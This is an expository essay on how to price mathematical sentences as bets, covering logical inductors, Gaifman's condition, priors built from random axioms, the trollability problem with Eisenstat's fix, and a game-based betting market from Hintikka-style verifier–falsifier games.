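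Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in "every number has property P" should approach certainty as one checks more and more numbers and they all have it. Logical inductors don't meet this demand, so the objection about quantifiers is correct. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can meet it while also having coherent prices in the limit. PA decides every sentence that a machine can check, so the prices of these sentences tend to the truth. Coherence and Gaifman's demand would then extend this to sentences with one quantifier, then to sentences with two, and so on through all of arithmetic. But no computable rule has values that approach the truth for every Σ2 sentence.

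Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the prices depend on one theory, which is harder to answer. The price of Con(PA) tends to $1 if the deductive process lists theorems of ZFC, but to less than $1 if it lists only theorems of PA. Nothing in the market determines which list the bettors should use.

One could start with a much weaker list, containing only the theorems of pure logic, and let people bet on the axioms of set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if ZFC is consistent, the limiting prices give a positive probability that all its axioms hold together. (This isn't obvious, because ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and if each had an independent 50% chance of holding, the probability that they all held would be zero.) But trading would never reveal whether ZFC can be trusted. Pure logic neither proves nor refutes the axioms, so their prices would depend on the traders' starting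 budgets and strategies, and no evidence about sets would correct them.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also doubt that the method extends easily beyond formal logic. Garrabrant and colleagues do allow for other subjects. For example, the basic sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, with the camera's output replacing the list of theorems. But the quantifier problem would remain. After a thousand images in which a pixel was lit, the market might put a high price on the pixel being lit in the next image, without its price for "this pixel is always lit" approaching $1.

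### Is a gain in plausible worlds a gain?

The trader who bought CH below 40 cents and sold it above 60 made a profit in cash. The trader who bought φ and ψ spent $5 on shares that will never pay out, and if the prices stayed at 20 and 30 cents forever, it couldn't profit by selling them either. Counting only cash, it has lost $5. It has a gain only because the rules value its shares in each plausible world.

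In a logical inductor, the trader could eventually turn this gain into cash. The price of "φ or ψ" tends to $1, so by the laws of probability the limiting prices of φ and ψ add up to at least $1, and the ten pairs will sell for about $10 or more. This argument is arguably circular, because the prices add up in this way only under a criterion that already treats the pairs as worth $10. The market maker could avoid this by offering to buy back one share of φ and one of ψ together for $1 once "φ or ψ" has been proved. The trader could then take the $5 gain in cash, and the market maker would be no worse off, because it owes at least $1 on each pair in every remaining world.

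No such clause would help the trader in the non-dogmatism argument. Suppose φ is "PA is inconsistent", its price tends to zero, and the trader has bought a thousand shares for just under $1 in total. If PA is consistent, the shares are worthless in the standard model and will never pay. Reselling them would bring in almost nothing, because the price has fallen faster than the number of shares has grown. The trader has lost nearly all its money, yet it counts as exploiting the market because its shares are worth $1,000 in some plausible world.

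The definition even counts gains that later disappear. If a trader owns a hundred cheap shares in a sentence on day 50 and the sentence is refuted on day 51, the high valuation from day 50 still belongs to the set that must have no upper bound.

The best defence of this rule is based on the market maker's risk. A market maker that let the price of "PA is inconsistent" fall to zero would have promised to pay a thousand dollars, or a million, if anyone ever derived a contradiction from PA, and would have collected less than a dollar in total. Somebody who can't rule out a contradiction has reason to charge more. This defence works less well for CH, since no discovery in ZFC could ever require the market maker to pay. At most, one can say that the bettors might someday adopt an axiom that settles CH, and would then regret having treated either answer as impossible.

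The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* distinguishes these two parts of the criterion. One forbids prices that let a trader gain in every plausible world, and the other forbids severe underpricing, which lets a trader gain without limit in some plausible world. The post reports that, because of the second part, a trader could exploit even the limiting prices of a logical inductor if someone listed them unchanged every day.

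Suppose a trader faces fixed, coherent prices. It takes an independent sentence and buys either the sentence or its negation, whichever is cheaper, for at most 50 cents. It adds the sentence it bought to the theory as an axiom and finds another sentence that is independent of the enlarged theory. It then buys a share in the first choice combined with either the new sentence or its negation, whichever combination is cheaper, for at most 25 cents. After ten such steps, the trader has ten shares that cost less than $1 altogether, and because each enlarged theory is consistent, there is a plausible world where the shares are each worth $1. A logical inductor avoids this by changing its prices. The prices of the sentences the trader has chosen can rise after a purchase, so the next share may cost more than half as much as the last.

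The final prices fail a criterion that the prices leading up to them meet, which seems odd. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, because it restricts how prices approach their limit as well as what the limit is. Sam Eisenstat and others have since considered a weaker criterion that fixed prices can meet. But any single method of setting prices that meets the weaker criterion for every possible list of theorems also meets the original one, so fixed prices can meet the weaker one only if someone chooses them in advance to suit one particular list.

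Bettors who are sure that PA is consistent can add Con(PA) to the list of theorems. The worlds in which the trader was rich then stop being plausible, and the price of "PA is inconsistent" can fall to zero. But the enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the trader can start again with the sentence "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent".

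## What price should an independent sentence have?

In the limit, a logical inductor prices every independent sentence above $0 and below $1. Ann can still choose almost any price in that range, and the laws of probability do little to narrow it.

### Coherent prices are weights on completions

Suppose Ann has a price for every sentence of arithmetic. She charges $1 for anything PA proves and nothing for anything PA refutes. If PA proves that two sentences can't both be true, her price for "A or B" is her price for A plus her price for B. Gaifman showed in 1964 that we can get any such prices by spreading a total weight of 1 over the completions of PA and pricing each sentence at the weight on the completions that contain it. Garrabrant and colleagues use this result for their own limiting prices.

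To recover the weights from Ann's prices, we list all the sentences and split the weight at each one. If the first sentence is A and costs 60 cents, A gets a weight of 0.6 and not-A gets 0.4. If the second is B, the 0.6 splits according to her prices for "A and B" and "A and not-B". A combination that contradicts PA costs nothing, so it gets no weight. If we follow the splits forever without entering a branch of zero weight, we decide every sentence without contradicting PA, and the result is a completion.

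The theorem tells us how prices depend on each other. For example, PA proves that Goodstein's theorem implies Con(PA), but it doesn't prove the converse, so there are three kinds of completion. Here are two ways of weighting them:

| Con(PA) | Goodstein's theorem | Ann's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| True | False | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| False | False | 0.05 | 0.98 |

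Ann prices Con(PA) at 95 cents and Goodstein's theorem at 90. Bob prices them at 2 cents and 1 cent. Both sets of prices are coherent, because coherence requires only that Goodstein's theorem cost no more than Con(PA). Any price for a single independent sentence is coherent, because we can get a price of p by putting weight p on a completion that contains the sentence and the rest on one that doesn't.

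### What logical induction adds

Logical inductors obey a further rule, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the *Occam bounds*. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given sentence. There is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that the limiting price is

at least C · 2^(−κ) if the theory doesn't refute the sentence, and
at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ) if the theory doesn't prove it.

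Suppose the shortest program that prints Con(PA) takes 1,000 bits. Even if C were as large as 1, these bounds would only keep the price at least about 10^−301 dollars away from $0 and $1. C is probably much smaller, and it varies from one logical inductor to another.

The bounds are more informative for long lists of sentences. Suppose we add a new name c to the language, and no axiom of the theory restricts which number c is. The sentences "c = 0", "c = 1", "c = 2" and so on exclude each other, so their prices can't add up to more than $1, and nearly all of them must be tiny. But "c = 10^100" has a very short description, so the Occam bounds give it a much higher minimum price than they give "c = n" for a typical hundred-digit number n.

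This still doesn't give Ann a specific price for a particular sentence. If the theory doesn't constrain some finite collection of propositions, we can choose any coherent prices for them and find a logical inductor whose limiting prices are as close to those as we like.

### The price of "PA is consistent"

Con(PA) shows what the leftover weight consists of. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, consider the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, it can prove each of these sentences by checking every string of up to f(n) symbols. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to $1, as it does for the individual cases of Goodstein's theorem.

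A market that priced every theory as consistent until someone found a contradiction would also pass this test. But a logical inductor can learn to price inconsistent theories correctly before anyone finds their contradictions. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories one after another, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

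Yet the price of Con(PA) itself stays below $1, because PA doesn't prove it. Suppose the limiting price is 70 cents. Then the remaining 0.3 of the weight is on completions in which PA is inconsistent. In these completions, the "proof" of 0 = 1 is coded by a non-standard number, and its length is greater than every ordinary number, because PA rules out each ordinary length.

A share in "PA is inconsistent" costs 30 cents, but the price of a share in "PA has a contradiction with at most k symbols" tends to zero, whatever k we write down. Similarly, if a program never halts but PA can't prove this, the price of "it halts" does not tend to zero, even though the price of "it halts within f(n) steps" does.

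### Gaifman's condition on general claims

Somebody who is betting on the ordinary numbers will probably think 30 cents is too much for a contradiction that can't have any ordinary length. Gaifman's condition removes this kind of weight. It requires that

price of "every number has P" = limit, as n grows, of the price of "0, 1, …, n all have P".

For consistency, every price on the right is $1, so Con(PA) must cost $1 as well.

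The condition also affects how much Ann can learn from examples. PA must not settle the examples in advance, so suppose a new symbol records the results of an endless series of coin tosses. "Every toss lands heads" costs 20 cents. After n heads in a row, the conditional probability that every toss lands heads is 0.20 divided by the price of "the first n tosses land heads". This probability rises towards 100% if that price falls towards 20 cents as n grows, but it never exceeds 40% if the price never falls below 50 cents, however many heads Ann sees. The other 30 cents cover completions where every ordinary toss lands heads and some toss with a non-standard number lands tails.

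Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove that confidence in a general claim tends to certainty as its cases come true if and only if the claim starts with a positive price and Gaifman's condition holds for it. In one of their examples, all the probability is on a single model where a property holds for every ordinary number and fails for one extra number. A bet on each case then costs $1, while a bet on the general claim costs $0.

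In pure arithmetic, the condition and coherence together force the price of every true sentence to be $1 and of every false one to be $0, one quantifier at a time. Only one price list satisfies both requirements, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define it, so no program can compute it.

### What happens if we ask only for true Π1 sentences

Even the weaker goal of bringing the price of every true Π1 sentence to $1 conflicts with pricing all other sentences reasonably. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved this in 2013 for programs that produce prices each day, with the price of every sentence approaching a limit. If the limiting prices are coherent and equal $1 for every theorem of PA and every true Π1 sentence, then some *true* Π2 sentence has a limiting price of $0.

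The abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) states the conclusion slightly differently, as the claim that some short true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. A short argument extends this to a limiting probability of zero.

False Π2 sentences cost nothing in the limit. If "for every x there is a y" is false, then some x has no y. "There is no y for this x" is a true Π1 sentence, so in the limit it costs $1 and its negation costs nothing. The Π2 sentence implies that negation, so it costs nothing either.

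We then use Gödel's coding to write a sentence D that is equivalent to

"for every k there is a day after day k on which the price of D is below 1/k dollars".

D is a Π2 sentence because a program computes the prices. Suppose D is false. Then for some k, the price of D never falls below 1/k after day k, so its limit is positive. But we have just shown that the price of a false Π2 sentence has a limit of zero. D must therefore be true, so its price falls below every positive amount on later and later days. Since the price has a limit, that limit must be zero.

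A bookmaker with these prices will eventually sell shares in a true sentence for almost nothing. A logical inductor avoids this mistake because PA doesn't refute D, so the price of D stays above zero. It instead makes the milder mistake of keeping the prices of Con(PA) and other unprovable Π1 truths below $1. Any computable, coherent set of prices has one of these two kinds of error.

### A prior that keeps Gaifman's condition

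Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition and give up computability. They also want every sentence to have a positive price unless there is good reason to exclude it, because evidence can never raise a price of zero. They can't require this for every consistent sentence. If the only names for numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, a model of PA in which "PA is inconsistent" is true contains a "proof" that has no name, and Gaifman's condition gives such models probability zero. They therefore require a positive price only for sentences that are true in some *separating* model, where every false general claim has a counterexample that the language can name.

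*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* sets prices by giving weights to models. We list all the sentences that are true in some separating model. For the ith sentence on the list, we choose a separating model where it is true and give that model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. The price of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen models where it is true.

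A bettor with these prices can learn from examples any general claim that has a separating model. But no program can produce the list of sentences, because it would have to determine which ones are true in such a model. A program cannot approach the prices gradually either, because Sawin and Demski's result rules out any computable approximation, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. Once the bettor accepts PA, every true sentence of arithmetic costs $1, and no formula can define that price list.

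### Drawing axioms at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) proposes prices that a program can approach. We draw sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and add each to a list unless it contradicts those already there. If we continue forever, every sentence or its negation eventually joins the list. The price of a sentence is the probability that the sentence joins rather than its negation.

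Suppose Ann starts with the axioms of PA and, for simplicity, can draw only four sentences, all equally likely: Con(PA), Goodstein's theorem, and their negations. If she draws Goodstein's theorem first, Con(PA) follows. If she draws "PA is inconsistent" first, Goodstein's theorem is false. If she draws either of the others first, the remaining question is a coin toss. Goodstein's theorem is therefore true with probability 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 37.5%, and Con(PA) with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 62.5%.

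These numbers depend on the probabilities of the draws. The forum post *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* instead proposes choosing the prices that would earn the best score if an adversary picked the true model. If we score Ann by the logarithm of her price for each true sentence among the four, this rule gives 50 cents for both.

| How Ann sets her prices | Con(PA) | Goodstein's theorem |
|---|---|---|
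| Random draws, all four sentences equally likely | $0.625 | $0.375 |
| Random draws, Goodstein's theorem three times as likely as each of the others | $0.75 | $0.625 |
| Best score in the worst case | $0.50 | $0.50 |

In a full language, nobody can carry out the random draws exactly, because no program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. Demski's program makes repeated attempts. In each attempt, it searches for contradictions for a limited time, longer than in the previous attempt, and removes a sentence if it finds any. The share of attempts in which a sentence ends up on the list converges to that sentence's price.

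Demski acknowledges that confidence in a general claim need not tend to certainty as its cases come true. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows why this is hard to fix. Any consistent sentence might be drawn first, so all of them have positive prices. But prices that a program can approach can't be positive for every consistent sentence and also be $1 for every true Π1 sentence.

Favouring short sentences also causes a stranger problem. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a workshop in December 2013, considers about 10^100 unrelated sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Suppose Ann learns only that exactly 90% of them are true. She should presumably pay about 90 cents for any one. But in the random draws, each φ(n) is a fair coin toss until about 2 × 10^99 of them are on the list. By then about 10^99 are false, which uses up the whole 10%, so all the rest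 must be true. Since φ(0) is short, it tends to come up early, while the tosses are still fair. Ann therefore pays only about 50 cents for it, even though it differs from the others only in that 0 is easy to write.

### Steering a bettor with true theorems

Ann also has to change her prices when somebody proves a theorem. The obvious method is to condition on the theorem, by removing the weight on cases where it is false and scaling up the rest. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a forum post, shows that if Ann does this, someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push her price for an undecided sentence almost anywhere without telling her anything false.

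Suppose Ann's prices respect "and", "or" and "not", a program can compute them, and every theorem has a positive price. Bob wants to lower her price for A, which is 50 cents. He looks for a theorem B that Ann considers no more than 50% likely if A is true. Suppose her weights are as follows:

| | B is true | B is false |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A is false | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Bob announces "if A, then B", which is a theorem because B is. Ann removes only the 0.30 entry, so her probability for A falls to 20/70, or 29%. If Bob had announced B itself, she would have removed the whole right-hand column, and her probability for A would have fallen only to 20/45, or 44%. Bob has told her about a consequence of A that she found unlikely, without telling her that the consequence holds anyway.

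Bob can always find a suitable B. If he couldn't, Ann's probabilities given A would be above 50% for every theorem and below 50% for every refutable sentence. A program could then answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence by looking at her prices. But there is a sentence equivalent to "the program answers no to this sentence". The program always gives an answer, and PA can verify which one. If the answer is no, PA proves the sentence, and if it is yes, PA refutes it. The program is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. This version of the argument is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

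Each such announcement at least halves the odds on A. After ten of them, odds of 1 to 1 have become 1 to 1,024 or lower. Bob can then raise the price by announcing theorems of the form "if not-A, then B", and lower it again. If A is independent of PA, no proof or refutation ever stops him, and the price may never settle. Bob can also make money by buying A when he has pushed its price down to a cent and selling it when he has pushed the price up to 99 cents.

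A milder version of this may happen in ordinary mathematics. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who learn about it may come to doubt the axiom. Their doubt can be reasonable, but it shows how much belief in an axiom can depend on which consequences somebody brings up first. Conditioning on "this sentence is provable" instead of on the sentence itself doesn't help Ann much. The same post shows that Bob can still steer her prices for many sentences, though under somewhat different conditions.

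### Taking account of what was announced next

Ann's mistake is like estimating the mix of colours in a ball pit without asking how somebody chose which balls to show you. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the correction that Sam Eisenstat found.

Eisenstat also draws sentences at random, but rejects a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can check this with a truth table. The important change is to treat the order of the draws as the order in which sentences will be announced. When Bob announces a theorem, Ann conditions on its being *the next sentence announced*, not just on its being true, and then expects the random draws to continue from there.

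Suppose the sentence A has a 5% chance of coming up on any draw, and so does its negation. As long as the announcements haven't settled A, either could be drawn next, so the price of A must stay between 5 and 95 cents, whichever theorems Bob chooses.

To compare the two methods, suppose Ann is equally likely to draw A, any of ten other sentences, or the negation of any of the eleven. Bob announces that A implies the first of the ten, then that A implies the second, and so on. For ordinary conditioning, suppose also that she starts by treating the eleven sentences as independent and each 50% likely.

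| Implications announced | Price of A with ordinary conditioning | Price of A with Eisenstat's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1 | $0.33 | $0.375 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $0.29 |
| 10 | $0.001 | $0.09 |

Bob can still influence the price of A, but he can't push it below 1/22 of a dollar, or about 4.5 cents, because A is one of 22 equally likely sentences.

Eisenstat's prices also converge, whatever order Bob chooses. Ann can pick a finite set of sentences so large that the draws will almost certainly reach A before any sentence that is outside the set and will never be announced. Bob's announcements can reveal only finitely many relations among the sentences in the set. Once they have revealed all of these, and most of the other sentences likely to be drawn have been settled, further theorems barely affect the price of A. The limit depends only on which sentences Bob eventually announces.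 If he eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limiting prices correspond to weights on the completions of PA.

Under her model, Ann expects the world to eventually announce either A or its negation. But if A is independent of PA and Bob announces only theorems of PA, he will never announce either. Her price for A is then, oddly, the probability of an event that she goes on expecting forever.

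### Is there a right price?

A sentence of arithmetic arguably has a single right price: $1 if it is true in the standard model, and nothing otherwise. Somebody who knew all the facts would pay this price, and Gaifman's condition leads to the same answer. But Ann can't follow this rule, because no program can find these prices in general. A program that gets all the true Π1 sentences right must completely reject some true Π2 sentence. If Ann honestly prices an open conjecture at 60 cents, she isn't irrational just because the right price turns out to be $1.

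Others accept that many prices are permissible, a view the constructions above seem to support. Hahn remarks that many coherent priors are possible, and the workshop therefore looked for further requirements. But the prices in these examples differ for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Nobody should trust PA less because its consistency takes more symbols to state in one notation than in another. If Ann's best reason for 62 cents is the way she draws sentences, Bob learns mostly about her notation from her price.

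She usually does have better reasons. Mennen objects that logical induction uses only the proofs of one formal theory as evidence, although no single theory accounts for all the evidence about mathematics. Physical experiments might also be evidence, as might the intuitions of mathematicians who can't explain how they reached them. The axioms of PA appear to be true of the ordinary numbers, which is a good reason to be confident of Con(PA) but isn't a proof in PA. A market based only on PA's theorems can't take this reason into account, so its price of 70 cents is no argument against someone who would pay 99. Mennen doubts that anyone will soon write an algorithm that uses all these kinds of evidence.

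Mennen suggests opening markets only in sentences that are sure to be settled, which would leave independent sentences with no price. If no procedure would settle a bet on a mathematical claim, we can still think about how likely it is without giving it a probability. But refusing to price Con(PA) goes too far, because under the pay-and-reclaim rule its price has clear consequences even though PA never proves or refutes it.

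The suggestion is more convincing for CH. There is no agreed standard model of set theory to fix the right price, and no calculation could count against any price Ann chose. She can still keep her prices for CH and related sentences coherent, but 20 cents and 80 cents are equally defensible prices for CH until she has said what she would accept as evidence.

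## Can two bettors settle the matter by playing a game?

Ann and Bob can supply the evidence themselves instead of relying on a list of theorems. For example, if Ann believes the twin prime conjecture and Bob doubts it, Bob can name a number, and Ann then has to produce a pair of twin primes larger than that number. Logicians have used such games since the late 1950s to explain what "some" and "every" mean. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh turned them into a betting contract.

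### Hintikka's game

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described a game between a *verifier*, who defends a sentence, and a *falsifier*, who attacks it. If the sentence starts with "there is an x", the verifier picks a number for x. If it starts with "for every x", the falsifier picks. The verifier also chooses which half of "A or B" to defend, and the falsifier chooses which half of "A and B" to attack. For "not A", the players swap roles and continue with A. Each move makes the sentence simpler, until only a checkable claim about particular numbers is left. The verifier wins if that claim is true.

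The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces the idea to Charles Peirce, who in 1898 explained the difference between "every" and "some" by who chooses the object.

A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's move in every position, and a winning strategy wins whatever the opponent does. The verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true. If "for every x there is a y" is true, the verifier can answer each x with the smallest y that works. If it is false, the falsifier can name an x for which no y works.

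So far, this only restates the usual definition of truth in terms of games, as Berardi points out in *A 4-hours Course in Recursive Game Theory for Classical Arithmetic* (2014). A strategy can be any rule, including one that no program could follow. According to Boyer and Sandu's *Between proof and truth* (2012), Hintikka argued for allowing only strategies that a program can follow. This restriction suits bettors, who have to work out their moves.

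Betting also gives the players a motive that the game otherwise lacks, because the winner gets a dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about Hintikka's account of what a player achieves by winning, in which a person looks for objects while a hostile Nature tries to prevent success.

### Options and obligations

In the contract that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose, a share in "some number has property P" is an *option*. Its holder may choose any finite set of numbers and swap the share for one in "at least one number in this set has P". A share in "every number has P" is an *obligation*. The opponent chooses a finite set, and the holder must swap the share for one in "all the numbers in this set have P". Once no quantifiers are left, somebody checks the remaining claim, and the share pays $1 or nothing.

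Suppose Ann pays 80 cents for a share in the twin prime conjecture, Bob pays 20 cents for a share in its negation, and a third party holds the dollar.

| Move | Ann's share is now a share in |
|---|---|
| Start | "Beyond every x there is a twin prime pair" |
| Bob chooses 100 and 1,000 | "There is a pair beyond 100 and a pair beyond 1,000" |
| Ann offers the pairs starting at 101 and 1,019 | "101, 103, 1,019 and 1,021 are all prime" |

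The last claim is true, so Ann collects the dollar and is 20 cents ahead. Bob's loss doesn't show that the conjecture is true, because if there is a last twin prime pair, he could have won by naming a number beyond it.

Because Bob answers after Ann chooses her columns, the game avoids the errors that came from inspecting larger and larger windows of the checkerboard. The sentence in that example was "some column is entirely black", and a square was black if x ≥ y. If Ann offers columns 3 and 7, Bob answers with row 8, which is white in both. On the board where each column x has its only white square in row 10^x, he answers with row 10^3 for column 3 and row 10^7 for column 7.

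Hintikka's players choose one number at a time. Choosing a finite set instead helps a bettor who knows that one of several examples works but not which one. Suppose program 1 searches the digits of π and halts if it finds a hundred 7s in a row before a hundred 8s, and program 2 halts if the 8s come first. At most one of them can halt. If Ann has a share in "some program on this list runs forever" and both programs are on the list, she can choose the pair. Bob would then have to name times by which both had halted, which is impossible. If she could choose only one program, she might pick one that halts.

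### A market of traders and players

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh build a market around this contract. Each agent is a program with a starting budget, a *trader* that places orders, and a *player* that makes moves in the game. Every polynomial-time agent eventually joins, and the budgets add up to a finite amount. Agents can't spend money they don't have or sell shares they don't own. An agent bets against a sentence by buying its negation.

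For each sentence A, the market finds a price p at which the agents want as many shares in A at p as they want in not-A at 1 − p. Each share in A then has a matching share in not-A, and the two buyers have together paid exactly $1. The buyers' players play against each other for that dollar. Finding p is easy because agents place separate orders for each sentence and never buy more when the price rises. In logical induction, an order can depend on all the prices at once, so this step needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

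An agent exploits the market if its cash has a lower limit but no upper one. Only cash counts here, whereas logical induction also counts shares that would be valuable in some plausible world. Exploitation is impossible in this market because agents can win money only from each other and none can fall below zero, so no agent's cash can ever exceed the sum of all their budgets.

This would be true of many badly priced markets too. It becomes useful because every polynomial-time agent takes part: if some pattern in the prices would let an agent make unlimited gains, the pattern can't occur. For example, prices must converge, by the same resale argument as in logical induction, since an agent can resell shares without playing a single move. (If the opponent's move might change a share before the agent can resell it, the agent can trade the negation instead.)

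The main theorem is that the price of every *constructively true* sentence tends to $1. A sentence is constructively true if some program can play the verifier's side and beat every program on the other side. If the price of such a sentence were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, an agent could buy a share on each of those days, let the winning program play, and collect $1, gaining more than a cent each time. If the falsifier has a winning program instead, the price tends to zero, by the same argument applied to the negation.

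The winning program may need far more time than an agent has on any one day, so a player is allowed to pass until it has worked out its move.

### An opponent who never moves

The proof of the main theorem has a gap because it works only if the losing side eventually moves, and the rules allow players to pass. Suppose the twin prime conjecture is false and Bob names a number beyond the last pair. Ann's player can keep passing while it searches forever for a larger pair. Bob has a winning position, but only cash counts as a gain, and he never receives the dollar.

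The gap affects even sentences with two quantifiers. Every true Σ2 sentence is constructively true, because the winning program only needs to name an x that works for every y. Every true Π2 sentence is too, because a program can answer any x by searching for a y that works. If the prices of all these true sentences tended to $1, the prices of all false Σ2 sentences would tend to $0. Since a program can calculate the market's prices, they would then give a computable rule that is right about every Σ2 sentence, and we have seen that no such rule exists.

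The counterexample is again the sentence E, which in this market means "from some day on, the price of E is never above 50 cents". If E is true, a program can win by naming the right day, but the price does not tend to $1. The owners of not-E avoid defeat by never naming a later day with a higher price. If E is false, the owners of not-E have the winning program, and the owners of E can avoid defeat by passing forever. So the theorem can't hold for every constructively true sentence if players may pass forever.

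A deadline for each move would end the stalling, but it would also change the bet. If Ann had a year to answer, Bob could name a number so large that nobody would find a twin prime pair beyond it within a year, even if the conjecture is true. No program can calculate deadlines that are always long enough. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any program until its deadline and concluding that it never halts if it is still running.

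The bettors could instead keep playing forever, and the dollar would go each day to whoever is ahead. This extends the pay-and-reclaim rule to sentences with more quantifiers, but it makes solvency hard to check. If the value of Ann's share goes $1, $0, $1, $1, $0, $1 and so on, she may have to return any dollar she receives. It is then unclear how much of her cash is hers to bet, and she may have spent the dollar by the time Bob catches up. Playing the game only once avoids this problem but lets a bettor stall.

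### A true sentence that no program can always win

Even if both sides always moved promptly, a program might be unable to win the game for a true sentence. Let H be the sentence

"for every program p there is a time t such that, if p ever halts, it halts by t".

H is true, and PA can prove it. If p halts, let t be the time when it does, and if p never halts, any t will do.

In the game, Bob names a program p, Ann names a time t, and Bob names a time s. Ann loses only if p has halted by s but not by t. Suppose some program could always win for Ann. To find out whether a given p halts, we could use this program to get t, then run p until time t. If p hadn't halted by then, it never would, since otherwise Bob could win by naming the time when it does. This would solve the halting problem, so no program can always win for Ann. Berardi gives this argument in a general form.

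No program can always win for Bob either. He moves first, so a given program always makes the same opening move, and because H is true, Ann has a reply that defeats it. H is therefore neither constructively true nor constructively false, and the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Its price converges, but nobody has shown what the limit is. In a logical inductor based on PA, the price tends to $1 because H is a theorem of PA.

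The two markets differ in the opposite direction on some other sentences:

| Sentence | Does PA prove it? | Can a program always win the game for it? | Limiting price in a logical inductor based on PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) | No | Yes, the verifier has no moves to make | Below $1 |
| Goodstein's theorem | No | Yes, by running the sequence until it reaches 0 | Below $1 |
| H | Yes | No | $1 |

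The rules of the game don't depend on any theory, so Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem don't become harder to win just because PA can't prove them. Boyer and Sandu show more generally that a proof in PA doesn't always provide a program for winning the game, and that no sound proof system proves every sentence that a program can win. The second result follows from Gödel's theorem, because the verifier wins every true Π1 sentence without making a move, and no sound proof system proves them all.

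H has three alternating quantifiers, and no true sentence with fewer could serve as an example. A program can win even on a true Σ3 sentence, "there is an x such that for every y there is a z …", by naming a fixed x and then searching for z. Π3 is the first class where a true sentence may have no winning program, because the verifier's answer to x has to work for infinitely many possible later moves, and no search can confirm that it does.

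For each program p, the corresponding case of H is winnable, because some fixed t works and a program can output it. But no single program works for every p. If Bob knows which program Ann uses, he can write a p to beat it. His p calculates Ann's answer to p, waits until that time has passed, and then halts. (A program can refer to its own text by much the same coding that Gödel used.) Ann can switch to a program that gives larger answers, but Bob can then write another p.

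### Does the price still measure belief?

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh interpret their result in terms of *constructivism*, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that someone who asserts "there is an x" should be able to find one. On this view, a share in H is a bet on whether people can supply the times, and a price below $1 is reasonable because they can't always do this. If Ann is waiting for a program to finish, knowing that there is *some* time after which waiting is pointless doesn't help her unless she can find that time.

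But then the price doesn't measure belief in H. Ann can be certain of H because she has read a two-line proof, and still refuse to pay 90 cents for a share because she expects Bob to outwit her. Sentences that PA proves equivalent can also have different prices. PA proves both H and "1 + 1 = 2", and therefore that they are equivalent, but only the second is sure to cost $1 in the limit. No trader can remove the difference by buying H and selling "1 + 1 = 2", because a share in H pays only if its owner wins the game.

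This is a serious objection to treating the market as a general source of probabilities for mathematics, but it matters less for many of the sentences people want to bet on. The twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture and P ≠ NP all have the Π2 form, so whichever side is right has a winning program. For these sentences, the contract's weaknesses are that players can stall and that working out the moves can take a lot of computation.

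A change to the rules would make H winnable. In 1991, the logician Thierry Coquand proposed letting the verifier take back moves finitely many times. Ann starts by answering t = 0. If Bob replies with a time s by which p has halted, she changes her answer to s. Bob can't defeat this answer, because p has halted by then. Berardi reports that under this rule, a sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when some program can always win for the verifier.

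A verifier who keeps taking back moves forever is supposed to lose, which is a problem for a betting contract. No referee can ever establish that the verifier will go on forever, because the next answer might be the final one. Ann could collect if she was right, but Bob might never be able to, even if he was right.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a different use for the version with retractions, which is to measure the strength of a theory. In that version, a formal proof provides a program for playing the game. The theory's strength would be the most wealth an agent could acquire by following only the theory's proofs when it trades and plays.

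### Costs and missing probabilities

The theoretical market includes every possible player, however much work playing takes. In a real market, one side may have to do far more work than the other, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge would affect prices. In a bet on Goodstein's theorem, for example, Bob can name the starting number 4 in a moment, but Ann could not finish running the sequence in her lifetime.

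One proposal is a separate market for players, which would show how much a strategy costs. Suppose Ann is willing to pay 75 cents for a share and another 15 cents for a program to play it. The total of 90 cents, read as a 90% chance, is a better estimate of how likely she thinks she is to win than the share price alone. An automated market maker, software that always offers to trade at some price, would be hard to use. It would own shares and have to play the game with them, and it isn't obvious which player it should use.

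Another limitation is that, unlike ordinary probabilities, the market's limiting price for "some number has P" can't always equal the limit, as n grows, of its limiting prices for "some number up to n has P". Gaifman's condition requires this equality, and meeting it would make the price of every arithmetic sentence match the truth.

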